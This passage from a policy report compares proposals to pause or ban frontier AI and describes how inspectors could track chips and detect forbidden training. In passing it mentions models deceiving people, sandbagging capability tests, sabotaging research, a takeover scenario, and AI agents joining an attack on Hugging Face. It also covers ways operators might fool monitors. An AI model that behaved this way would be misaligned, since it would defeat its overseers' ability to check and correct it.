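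The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the same arithmetic, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so their owner could evade the approval requirement fairly easily. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, which would break the prohibition itself, would take about five years. The draft also restricts some research to slow algorithmic progress.

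An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and others could join. The drafters keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The parties could move the thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment and developers have put proper safeguards in place, which they say could take decades. With a council of two, the United States and China would presumably have to agree that this had happened. Either could hold out because it doubted the science or feared that the other would gain more from a restart. They could also agree to lift the ban too early.

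### A ban on capabilities

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed in the weeks before its introduction. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. In the later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across most domains. The earlier wording would have banned AGI, and a prosecutor could have argued that it banned models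 already on sale.

The newer wording still sets a lower bar than the usual definition of superintelligence. It also leaves a court to decide which domains count and whether to compare AI with an ordinary adult or the best specialist. Depending on those choices, AI could reach the threshold years earlier or later.

A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if its other abilities were narrow. Nobody can test for this directly, so the bill adds "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar has said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, and the last of these characteristics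 covers that most directly.

Deception is a difficult item on that list because current models already deceive people in tests, so a strict reading of the ban would cover much of today's market. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The ban's scope would therefore depend largely on how much deception regulators tolerated, and under what conditions.

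The pause would instead depend on compute, applying to systems whose training took 10^25 operations or more, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall below that threshold. The pause would start immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before deployment. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Serious violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

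The pause ends when an institution is ready, whatever the state of alignment research. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the department's leadership posts and write loose rules, while a hostile Senate could prolong it for years by refusing to confirm the nominees. But only a later Congress could lift the ban on superintelligence.

The bill remains in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would bind only those within reach of American law, though it directs the government to seek international agreements. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

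### How the thresholds compare

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. Aguirre included the cap on running speed, which is unusual, because a finished model with more compute can reason for longer or work as more copies at once, so a limit on training alone would still let developers make it more powerful.

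Below the caps, regulation would become stricter as a system combined more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A narrow tool would face light rules, and a system strong in all three would face the strictest. The caps would stay until an international agreement lifted them.

The table compares these limits with some known models. Its last column gives the number of H100s that would finish a run of that size in 30 days at 40% of peak speed.

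| Limit or model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: approval needed above this | 10^22 | 10 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10^23 | 300 |
| MIRI draft: prohibition above this | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 4 × 10^24 | 3,900 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | about 5 × 10^24 | 4,800 |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause from here up | 10^25 | 9,600 |
| Aguirre's cap | 10^27 | 960,000 |

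Current frontier models far exceed MIRI's limit. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, probably for four to six months. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, the training would have used about 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 500 times MIRI's limit. They are faster, so the true figure may be close to Aguirre's cap or above it. His proposal would therefore hold the frontier roughly where it is now, whereas MIRI's would return new training to about the scale of 2022.

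### A pause built into the chips

Compliance with limits on training runs has to be checked for as long as chips that can train models exist. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes removing those chips. Under their "hardwired pause", manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead.

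The idea depends on a difference between training and inference. Training adjusts the weights, so the chips have to store the intermediate results of each prediction, work backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error, and constantly exchange corrections with thousands of other chips. Inference only runs the network forwards with fixed weights, so a designer can restrict the operations that training needs and still make a chip that runs inference quickly.

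The strictest version builds the weights of one approved model into the chip's circuits. Three of the paper's authors explain in an article for Mint that such single-model chips already exist, but few customers want them because better models soon make them obsolete. A pause on new models would keep the chips useful for longer, so the policy would create demand for the hardware it relies on.

A looser version that let inference-only chips load any weights would leave a gap, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference. A violator could generate the model's answers on those chips and use a modest number of older chips to update the weights. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, another co-author, told Nautilus that manufacturers could make the chips run only approved models. That would close most of the gap, because each update turns the approved model into an unapproved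 one, which the chips could not run.

Such a rule is easiest to apply to production. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and one German firm supplies their mirrors. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one.

Existing chips would be harder to control. Until inference-only chips replaced them, governments would have to find and register nearly all of them and check that nobody was using them for training. Scientists could keep some in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for openly declared research. The authors concede that the pause might fail without a complete enough count of these chips. They also warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators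 stopped them from exploiting their position.

The study covers a pause of about ten years in which both the United States and China want to stop, provided each can confirm that the other has. The pause could last longer, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. The design's main advantage would come late in the pause, once the old chips were gone. A government that wanted to race again would then have to manufacture new ones first, and that delay would give its rivals warning. The need for new chips would also slow a legitimate restart if researchers solved alignment early.

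### Slowing companies without a ban

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier* shortly after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. It offers four options for rules that would slow American companies without permanently forbidding any system.

The simplest ban is a temporary halt, under which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They could keep earning money but would have no compute left for training. One flaw is that a company might stockpile training data before the halt and use it afterward.

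A longer-lasting rule would divide each company's compute, with at least 70% going to outside customers, at least 25% to safety research, and at most 5% to making models more capable. Auditors cannot easily tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be funding improvements its competitors could use. The published work might be less useful, however, because companies would avoid running safety experiments on their most valuable secret methods.

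Alternatively, a rule could bar companies from using an AI model in their own research until, say, nine months after it finished training. This would directly target recursive self-improvement, and it would slow progress most if AI-driven research turned out to be very fast. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

The most ambitious option is to cap risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would limit it to, for example, 1% a month. Even under that cap, three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for eighteen months would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe (1 − 0.99^54). The AI Futures Project derives the 1% figure from a scenario in which regulation lowers the risk of an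 irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40%, and acknowledges that such a risk is enormous by the standards of aviation.

A limit on risk would reward a company for choosing a safer method, which a limit on compute does not. But it depends on assessors reliably estimating the risk of something that has never happened, while the companies press them to lower the estimate. A government could also use the limit to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project thinks this is probably the best regime if governments run it well, but recommends starting with the simpler rules. All four options are meant for American companies at first and could later become part of an international agreement.

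### Is compute a good stand-in for danger?

Most of these designs count FLOP, which measure the computation that goes into a model and only indirectly indicate what it can do. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for thresholds to work well.

For example, most of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 went into an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Further training added a fairly small share and made the model much better at reasoning, so a regulator who tracked only total compute would have seen little change. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, makes the problem worse because the small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. A ban on large training runs would leave this route open if it allowed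 people to keep using existing large models and didn't restrict what developers may train on.

Inference is a further weakness. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists new paradigms and inference scaling (using more compute when a model runs to get better results) among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It rates their effect as almost impossible to reverse. The MIRI draft and the hardwired pause both allow extensive inference on existing models, so both rely on the assumption that no existing model becomes dangerous when many copies work together. That assumption has looked weaker since the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Aguirre's cap on the compute used to run a system helps somewhat, though several systems just under the cap could still cooperate.

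A single compute threshold also covers harmless work, such as a very large weather model, and misses small models trained on dangerous material. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, addressed the second problem by setting its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The best argument for compute is that a regulator can know it before training starts. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler add in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it is measurable and outsiders can verify it, and they recommend it as a first filter that triggers closer examination. Capability tests are more relevant, but they come after the model exists, and a company might train its model to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training the model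 further on the tested tasks and seeing whether it suddenly improves.

The objection is weaker against a ban with a low limit than against a licensing system. A ban can forbid some harmless runs and still work, provided nobody can build a dangerous system below the limit. Training Astra took some 500 times as much compute as MIRI's limit allows, and Astra is not a superintelligence. A developer who kept within the limit would therefore need to be roughly 500 times more efficient to match Astra. That margin is wide for now, but better algorithms and distillation will reduce it, which is why the draft also restricts research. Aguirre's cap has no comparable margin.

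A low limit also lengthens breakout time. A cluster just large enough to train up to 10^24 FLOP in a month would need 83 years to reach 10^27. A company that could lawfully train up to 10^27 in a month would already own everything it needed to exceed that limit.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What it bans | Whom it binds | What stays legal | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | New training above 10^24 FLOP, unapproved training above 10^22, some research, and more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites | Ideally every state, under a council that the United States and China lead | Current safe AI applications and small training runs | When AI development can proceed safely, possibly after decades |
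| Hardwired pause | Production of training-capable chips, and training of new frontier models | The United States, China and the countries that supply chipmakers | Inference on approved models, and declared research in preserves | After about ten years, or later if efficiency gains are slow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits; for a time, development of systems at 10^25 operations or more | People and companies under American law | Smaller models without the forbidden abilities; after the pause, advanced AI under a charter | The pause ends when the new department has staff and rules; the ban ends only if Congress repeals it |
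| Aguirre's caps | Training above 10^27 FLOP, and running a system above 10^20 FLOP per second | Developers in participating states | Everything below the caps, with stricter rules for more autonomous, general and capable systems | By international agreement |
| AI Futures Project options | Depending on the option: all frontier training for a time, too much compute for capabilities, recent models in AI research, or excessive risk | Frontier companies in the United States, and later elsewhere | Serving customers and publishing safety research | The government adjusts the limits as evidence comes in, or an international system replaces them |

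## How could inspectors tell that nobody is training a forbidden model?

Enforcing a limit on training depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide this work into three jobs: following new chips from the factory to a monitored site, finding the chips that people already own, and checking that nobody uses monitored chips for forbidden training. They compare eight proposals and ask how small a violation can become before each job gets too hard.

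### Why chips can be counted

Nobody can make advanced AI chips without a few companies that have little or no competition, including ASML and its mirror supplier, Zeiss. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins the two.

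Inspectors could see almost every new AI chip by monitoring a fairly small number of plants. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors start at the memory and processor factories and follow the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly to the site that will house them. The same factories make phone chips, but AI chips stand out because they have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

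A plant that can make frontier chips is too big and complex to build covertly, so a secret factory is not a near-term worry. That could change if much simpler chips became enough to train a dangerous model. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be easier to find than the small data centres that would be dangerous by that time.

The MIRI draft would also give each country 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and register its location, chip types, serial numbers and connections. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so owners could not simply report working chips as scrap. Owners would keep their chips and could continue using them remotely, much as cloud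 customers do now.

If tracking new chips works, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. The hidden stock would then shrink, because AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years.

### Finding the chips that already exist

That first search would be large. Epoch AI, a research group, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace most of these 4.5 million to their owners, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not show which building it is in. Epoch AI has identified sites holding only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites and used only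 public information.

Governments can order owners of computing clusters to declare them, and can demand sales records from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei, server makers and distributors. Equipment this expensive also leaves traces in customs papers, insurance policies and tax returns. Officials can interview technicians or offer to buy chips from owners who come forward. These methods suit a government that wants to find every chip on its territory, but they work much less well against a government that is hiding its own chips, because it can falsify the records. Still, Scher and colleagues expect even a classified programme to have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

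Foreign inspectors would therefore also want physical evidence. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, nearly all of which turns into heat. The computers fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but removing the heat takes large chillers or cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small would look unusual in satellite images. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hotel or hospital. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive exterior.

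Limited evidence from satellite images fits this pattern. One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

Electricity records are likewise better for finding large data centres than small ones. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, as do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors could visit all of these sites, and Scher and colleagues suggest checking that aluminium smelters have not become secret data centres. At a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, inspectors would have to pick out an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

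When evidence points to a building that a party has not declared, the MIRI draft allows another party to request a challenge inspection. A few minutes inside would usually settle the matter, since racks of servers are hard to mistake for anything else. But the draft's Executive Council has to approve the inspection, and its general rule is that active decisions need consensus, so with two members either could presumably block an inspection on its own soil. The provision is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a stronger rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it. Yet no state requested one in the convention's first quarter-century, largely because a wrong accusation is embarrassing and invites retaliation.

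Whistleblowers may be the best defence against a state that hides a site well. A large data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers and AI researchers, and any of them could talk, but a site with a few hundred chips might need only a handful of trusted staff. The draft would protect people who report violations and keep track of researchers with the relevant skills.

### What smugglers have already achieved

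US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, give some evidence of how many chips a real control regime misses. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The high end of that range is more than ten times the low end, which suggests that smuggled chips are hard to count.

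Prosecutors have uncovered only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company. MIRI's figures imply a price of about $31,000 a chip, so $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024.

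The 140,000 smuggled chips went to many buyers and included weaker models, but if they were all H100s in one place, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. They make up less than 1% of the world's 20.2 million chips, so a system that tracks 99% of all chips can still miss enough for a frontier training run. The AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate is that a good agreement could keep the unmonitored share of the world's compute as low as 0.1%. That would still be equivalent to about 20,000 chips. If those were all H100s in one cluster, they would reach MIRI's prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half and 10^26 in five months.

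A treaty might do better than export controls, because the Chinese authorities have had little reason to stop chips from entering their country. Under an agreement they wanted to keep, they would search for illegal clusters themselves. But a government that wanted to cheat could hide chips far more effectively than a smuggler could.

Legally exported chips cause a related problem. In early 2026 the United States began allowing conditional sales of the H200 to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain nearly a million of them, more than twice the number of comparable chips China's own factories would make that year. It argues that the conditions matter less than whether anyone can audit the chips once they are in China, where American leverage is limited. The sales at least leave a record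 of who bought what, which would help inspectors build a register later.

### Sixteen chips outside the monitored sites

At 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets people keep unmonitored would need five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues are more cautious. They assume a less precise number format that doubles the chip's peak speed, and half of that speed in practice, which gives 10^15 useful operations per second:

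10^22 / (16 × 10^15) = 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) = 62.5 million seconds, or about 2 years

Even at this speed, the chips would be getting old by the time their owner broke the prohibition, so 16 is a sensible limit for a single owner. Halving the limit would double the time needed to break the prohibition to four years, but inspectors would have to find even smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, which no satellite or electricity meter could detect. In practice the limit would restrict sellers and honest owners, and inspectors would catch dishonest owners mainly through sales records or informants.

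The limit protects less well against people who start from a finished model. The draft prohibits further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP, and 16 chips would reach that in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these are free to download. A small group could therefore download a capable model and, without being monitored, train it further up to the prohibited level.

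Many small clusters could also train a model together. Sixty-three sets of 16 chips, just over 1,000 in total, could reach 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days if they worked as efficiently as one cluster, though ordinary internet connections would greatly slow them. The draft also forbids linking sets to evade the limit and restricts research on training across scattered sites, so its allowance for small sets depends on that research making little progress.

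### Telling training from inference at a known site

The simplest way to check that a monitored data centre is not training a model is to switch it off. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that inspectors can confirm a shutdown by visiting the site, since idle chips use little power and need little cooling. But switching everything off would also end the use of existing AI, which most proposed bans are meant to preserve. More elaborate methods all try to keep permitted inference running.

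The most obvious difference between training a model and running one is the traffic between chips, because only training requires them to keep exchanging corrections to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of corrections at one byte each is a terabyte. Fast cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, so sending it takes 2.5 seconds. Answering text prompts needs far less, perhaps 20 kilobytes a second for a rack of about 100 chips. If inspectors replaced the fast cables and capped each rack at 100 kilobytes a second, sending the terabyte would take almost four months. Inspectors could make this change quickly and cheaply, although services that handle video would need a higher cap.

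Inspectors could also measure the electrical current supplied to a chip, because training repeats a cycle that shows up in it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a probe to record the current of one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. He then fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It caught all 188 episodes in which he hid training by alternating it with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two earlier detectors, which had learned from examples of training, did worse against some disguises they had not seen, and one caught only 43% of cases under the hardest disguise.

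One false alarm is not enough to estimate a rate. But if every chip produced false alarms at the rate seen in this test, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips. Kimpson also used a tiny model on a single chip and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

His most worrying result is that the operator can spoil the recording of permitted work on which the method relies, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's own chips. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of this calibration data blinded the detector to one form of hidden training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Testing the detector on ordinary training would not have exposed the problem, since it still flagged more than 99% of that. Inspectors would therefore need complete control of the chip while they made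 the recording.

Measuring network traffic or electrical current works poorly for detecting reinforcement learning, because a cheating developer could run the inference on its monitored chips and compute the weight updates at a small hidden site.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

To catch this, inspectors can check that the chips are running the model their operator declared. The operator records every prompt and answer, and the inspectors choose some at random and run them again on a separate machine. If a fraction *f* of the answers did not come from the declared model and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

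P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the answers are false, checking 500 gives a 99% chance of catching the operator. If only 0.01% are false, the same chance takes about 46,000 checks, which is still a tiny share of the answers a large data centre produces.

Rerunning a model to check its reported outputs works only if the same prompt produces the same output each time. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different outputs when run 1,000 times on the same prompt, even though it was set to always choose the likeliest next word. If inspectors have to tolerate such differences, a cheater can hide data in them.

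Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced nearly all of the variation to rounding. A chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles together. When Cankaya held these conditions fixed, standard software gave results identical to the last bit, except for some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. An operator would need to record only one extra number at each step, the count of requests handled together. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors might not need matching hardware. Cankaya tested it mainly on a small open model with about four billion weights.

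Inspectors also need to know that the operator has shown them everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. Each device would send inspectors a hash of all the traffic on its cable, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The operator would store the traffic and have to hand over whichever parts the inspectors later choose, and the inspectors could use the hashes to detect any substitution. The design covers only the recording, and a separate cluster would rerun the computations.

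Rerunning the answers exposes customers' conversations, and possibly the developer's methods, to whoever controls the machine used. That machine could sit inside the operator's building with a very slow connection to the outside, which would stop anyone from copying out a large model but not a short trade secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would avoid this exposure, but in small experiments they have required around a million times as much computing as the work they verify.

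### Three demanding conditions

Suppose a developer keeps 5% of its chips at a hidden site and the rest under inspection. Each inspected rack may send only 100 kilobytes a second, and recomputation leaves 1% of the output unexplained. The developer can send a 3-gigabyte compact version of its new model to the inspected chips in about eight hours. Those chips generate millions of attempts at tasks, and the developer smuggles out the best 1% in the unexplained part of the output. Training might continue at close to its normal efficiency, because the hidden site could not learn from many more attempts than that.

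Inspectors could block this scheme in any of three ways, at least for current training methods. They could recompute answers so accurately that less than 0.01% of the output goes unexplained, which would force the developer to discard 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. They could erase the monitored chips' memory every few minutes, before a 3-gigabyte model could finish transferring to them. Or they could make the operator prove that declared work accounts for more than 95% of its computing or memory. The monitored chips would then add little to what the hidden site could do alone.

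Nobody has yet demonstrated any of these in a working data centre. Recomputation is the closest, since Cankaya's results show that the unexplained part can be zero in the laboratory with suitable software. An operator might still leak data without changing the text, for instance through the timing of its answers.

Erasing memory is proving slow. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports tests by the engineering firm Amodo Design, which also hosted Kimpson's chip. The method fills a chip's memory with numbers that take a long time to calculate, and the chip must then return randomly chosen ones within about a thousandth of a second. A chip that had kept something else in its memory could not recalculate the missing numbers in time. Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. A wipe every few minutes is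 therefore impossible with this version, and even one every eight hours would use about 9% of the chips' time if the disks were kept elsewhere.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated a way to prove that declared work fills as much as 95% of a server. Amodo's technique might help, because the operator could keep all the spare memory full of such numbers while the server worked. Developers could then redesign their training methods, for example by dividing a model into thousands of parts small enough to stay within the limits. Meeting one of the conditions would perhaps delay them by a year, or less if AI systems did the redesigning.

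### Location checks and other functions on the chip

Much of this would be easier if the chips themselves reported where they were and what they were doing. A location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within *t* seconds shows that the chip is no further away than

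d = 200,000 km/s × t / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. An owner can make the chip look more distant by delaying its reply, but can make it look closer only by extracting its key and installing it in another device. If a chip stops replying, that proves nothing, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit.

Location checks are the most mature of the on-chip mechanisms. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for an American bill to require them, reports that prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations for the chip industry reply that nobody has tested the technology at scale and that it needs years of review. Even if it works, a location check would mainly help against smuggling and would reveal nothing about a forbidden training run in a declared building.

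Reporting how a chip is used is harder. Some recent chips can already produce a signed statement of the software they are running, as *AViD Workshop 2026* describes, and a chip could also keep a signed count of its operations or of the other chips it has exchanged data with. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the key is secure. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections in ordinary processors, and China would have reason to distrust a key installed by an American company. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules, and notes that engineers have hardly examined many of the ideas that policy proposals take for granted.

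Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones could be ready within months. Owners would then have to replace or retrofit their existing chips, which could take another year or more. This is why the MIRI draft starts with inspectors who have constant physical access. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still recommending that the government coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre.

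### How the proposals compare, and what they would catch

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows a mismatch between the popular measures and the most needed ones. The table gives the number of proposals, out of eight, that include each of several main measures.

| Job | Measures, with the number of proposals that include them | If a smaller cluster becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Register of chip locations (7), production tracking (6), detection of illegal trade (2) | Tracking still works, but covert factories eventually become possible |
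| Find hidden chips | Satellites (6), power monitoring (5), whistleblower protection (5) | Gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Check monitored chips | On-site inspectors (7), challenge inspections (6), rerunning declared work (3), moving chips into monitored sites (1) | Still works chip by chip, at greater cost |

The eight proposals focus mostly on chips that inspectors already know about. Aguirre's plan and one other contain no method for finding hidden sites, and only two of the eight address illegal trade, even though chip smuggling has been documented. The MIRI draft is among the most complete and is the only one that would gather scattered chips into monitored sites. It also sets the lowest training limit of the four proposals that specify one, so its inspectors would have to detect smaller violations than inspectors under the other three.

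Koopmanschap and Barten consider the third job solvable because they count on complete shutdown as a last resort at any monitored site. That is reasonable for stopping training, but it assumes that inspectors will notice when their other methods fail, and Kimpson's spoiled recordings gave no such warning. Military and intelligence data centres are another weakness. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks there to make the agreement acceptable, but those are the easiest places for a government to hide a project.

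The next table gives estimates of what a hidden cluster could do and how likely inspectors are to find it. The times assume H100s running at 40% of their peak speed of 10^15 operations per second.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Would inspectors find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Very likely, though a state could conceivably hide it |
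| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 10 months | Probably, unless the owner conceals it well |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Uncertain, and mostly through records or informants |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 79 years | Unlikely |
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 500 years | Only by luck or a tip |

*Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the study, concludes that a pause looks enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure comes from a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a determined state may be able to hide larger ones.

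Inspectors could probably catch anyone who tried to repeat a current frontier training run in secret. Even 10,000 hidden H100s would need most of a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra probably took several times that much compute. Inspectors could not reliably enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 hidden H100s would reach in a month. Using the methods of 2024 or 2025, a run of that size would produce a model roughly as capable as those released at the time. With better methods, the same chips would produce a stronger model, and inspectors would be no more likely to find them.

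## What can be done to those who break the ban?

Once inspectors find a forbidden training run, somebody has to stop it before it produces a dangerous model. A ban on superintelligence cannot rely on punishing people afterwards, as most laws can, because a violator who succeeded might be too powerful to punish, and an unaligned system would endanger everyone even if its makers were punished. The most important feature of each measure is therefore its effect on a run that has already started.

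| Measure | Who can impose it | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Domestic courts and regulators | None directly, since they arrive months or years later |
| Prison | Domestic courts | Arresting key staff may halt it |
| Loss of licence | Domestic regulators | Halts it if the company obeys |
| Seizure of chips | Domestic police, or a foreign state by force | Halts it |
| Sanctions | Foreign states | Little for months or years |
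| Export cut-off | States that supply chips and chipmaking machines | Little, since existing chips keep working |
| Sabotage | Foreign intelligence agencies | Delays it, perhaps without the owner noticing |
| Military strikes | Foreign armed forces | Halts it at the site they hit |

### Fines, prison and licences

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American export law sets a maximum criminal fine of $1 million per violation. Renting 100,000 H100s for five months at $2 an hour each costs about $720 million, so the American fine would be a minor expense for a company that can afford a frontier training run.

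A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if

p × F > G

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* the fine and *G* the gain from breaking the rule. If a forbidden model is worth $10 billion and the company has a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $20 billion. If the chance is 10%, the fine has to exceed $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Confiscating the model as well halves the required fine when the chance is 50%, but lowers it only to $90 billion when the chance is 10%.

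Prison deters individuals better than fines, which their employer could pay for them. American export law allows sentences of up to 20 years, the same maximum as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so a credible threat of prison for each of them could leave an illegal project short of staff. But the threat would do little to deter scientists in a secret government programme, because their government will not prosecute them.

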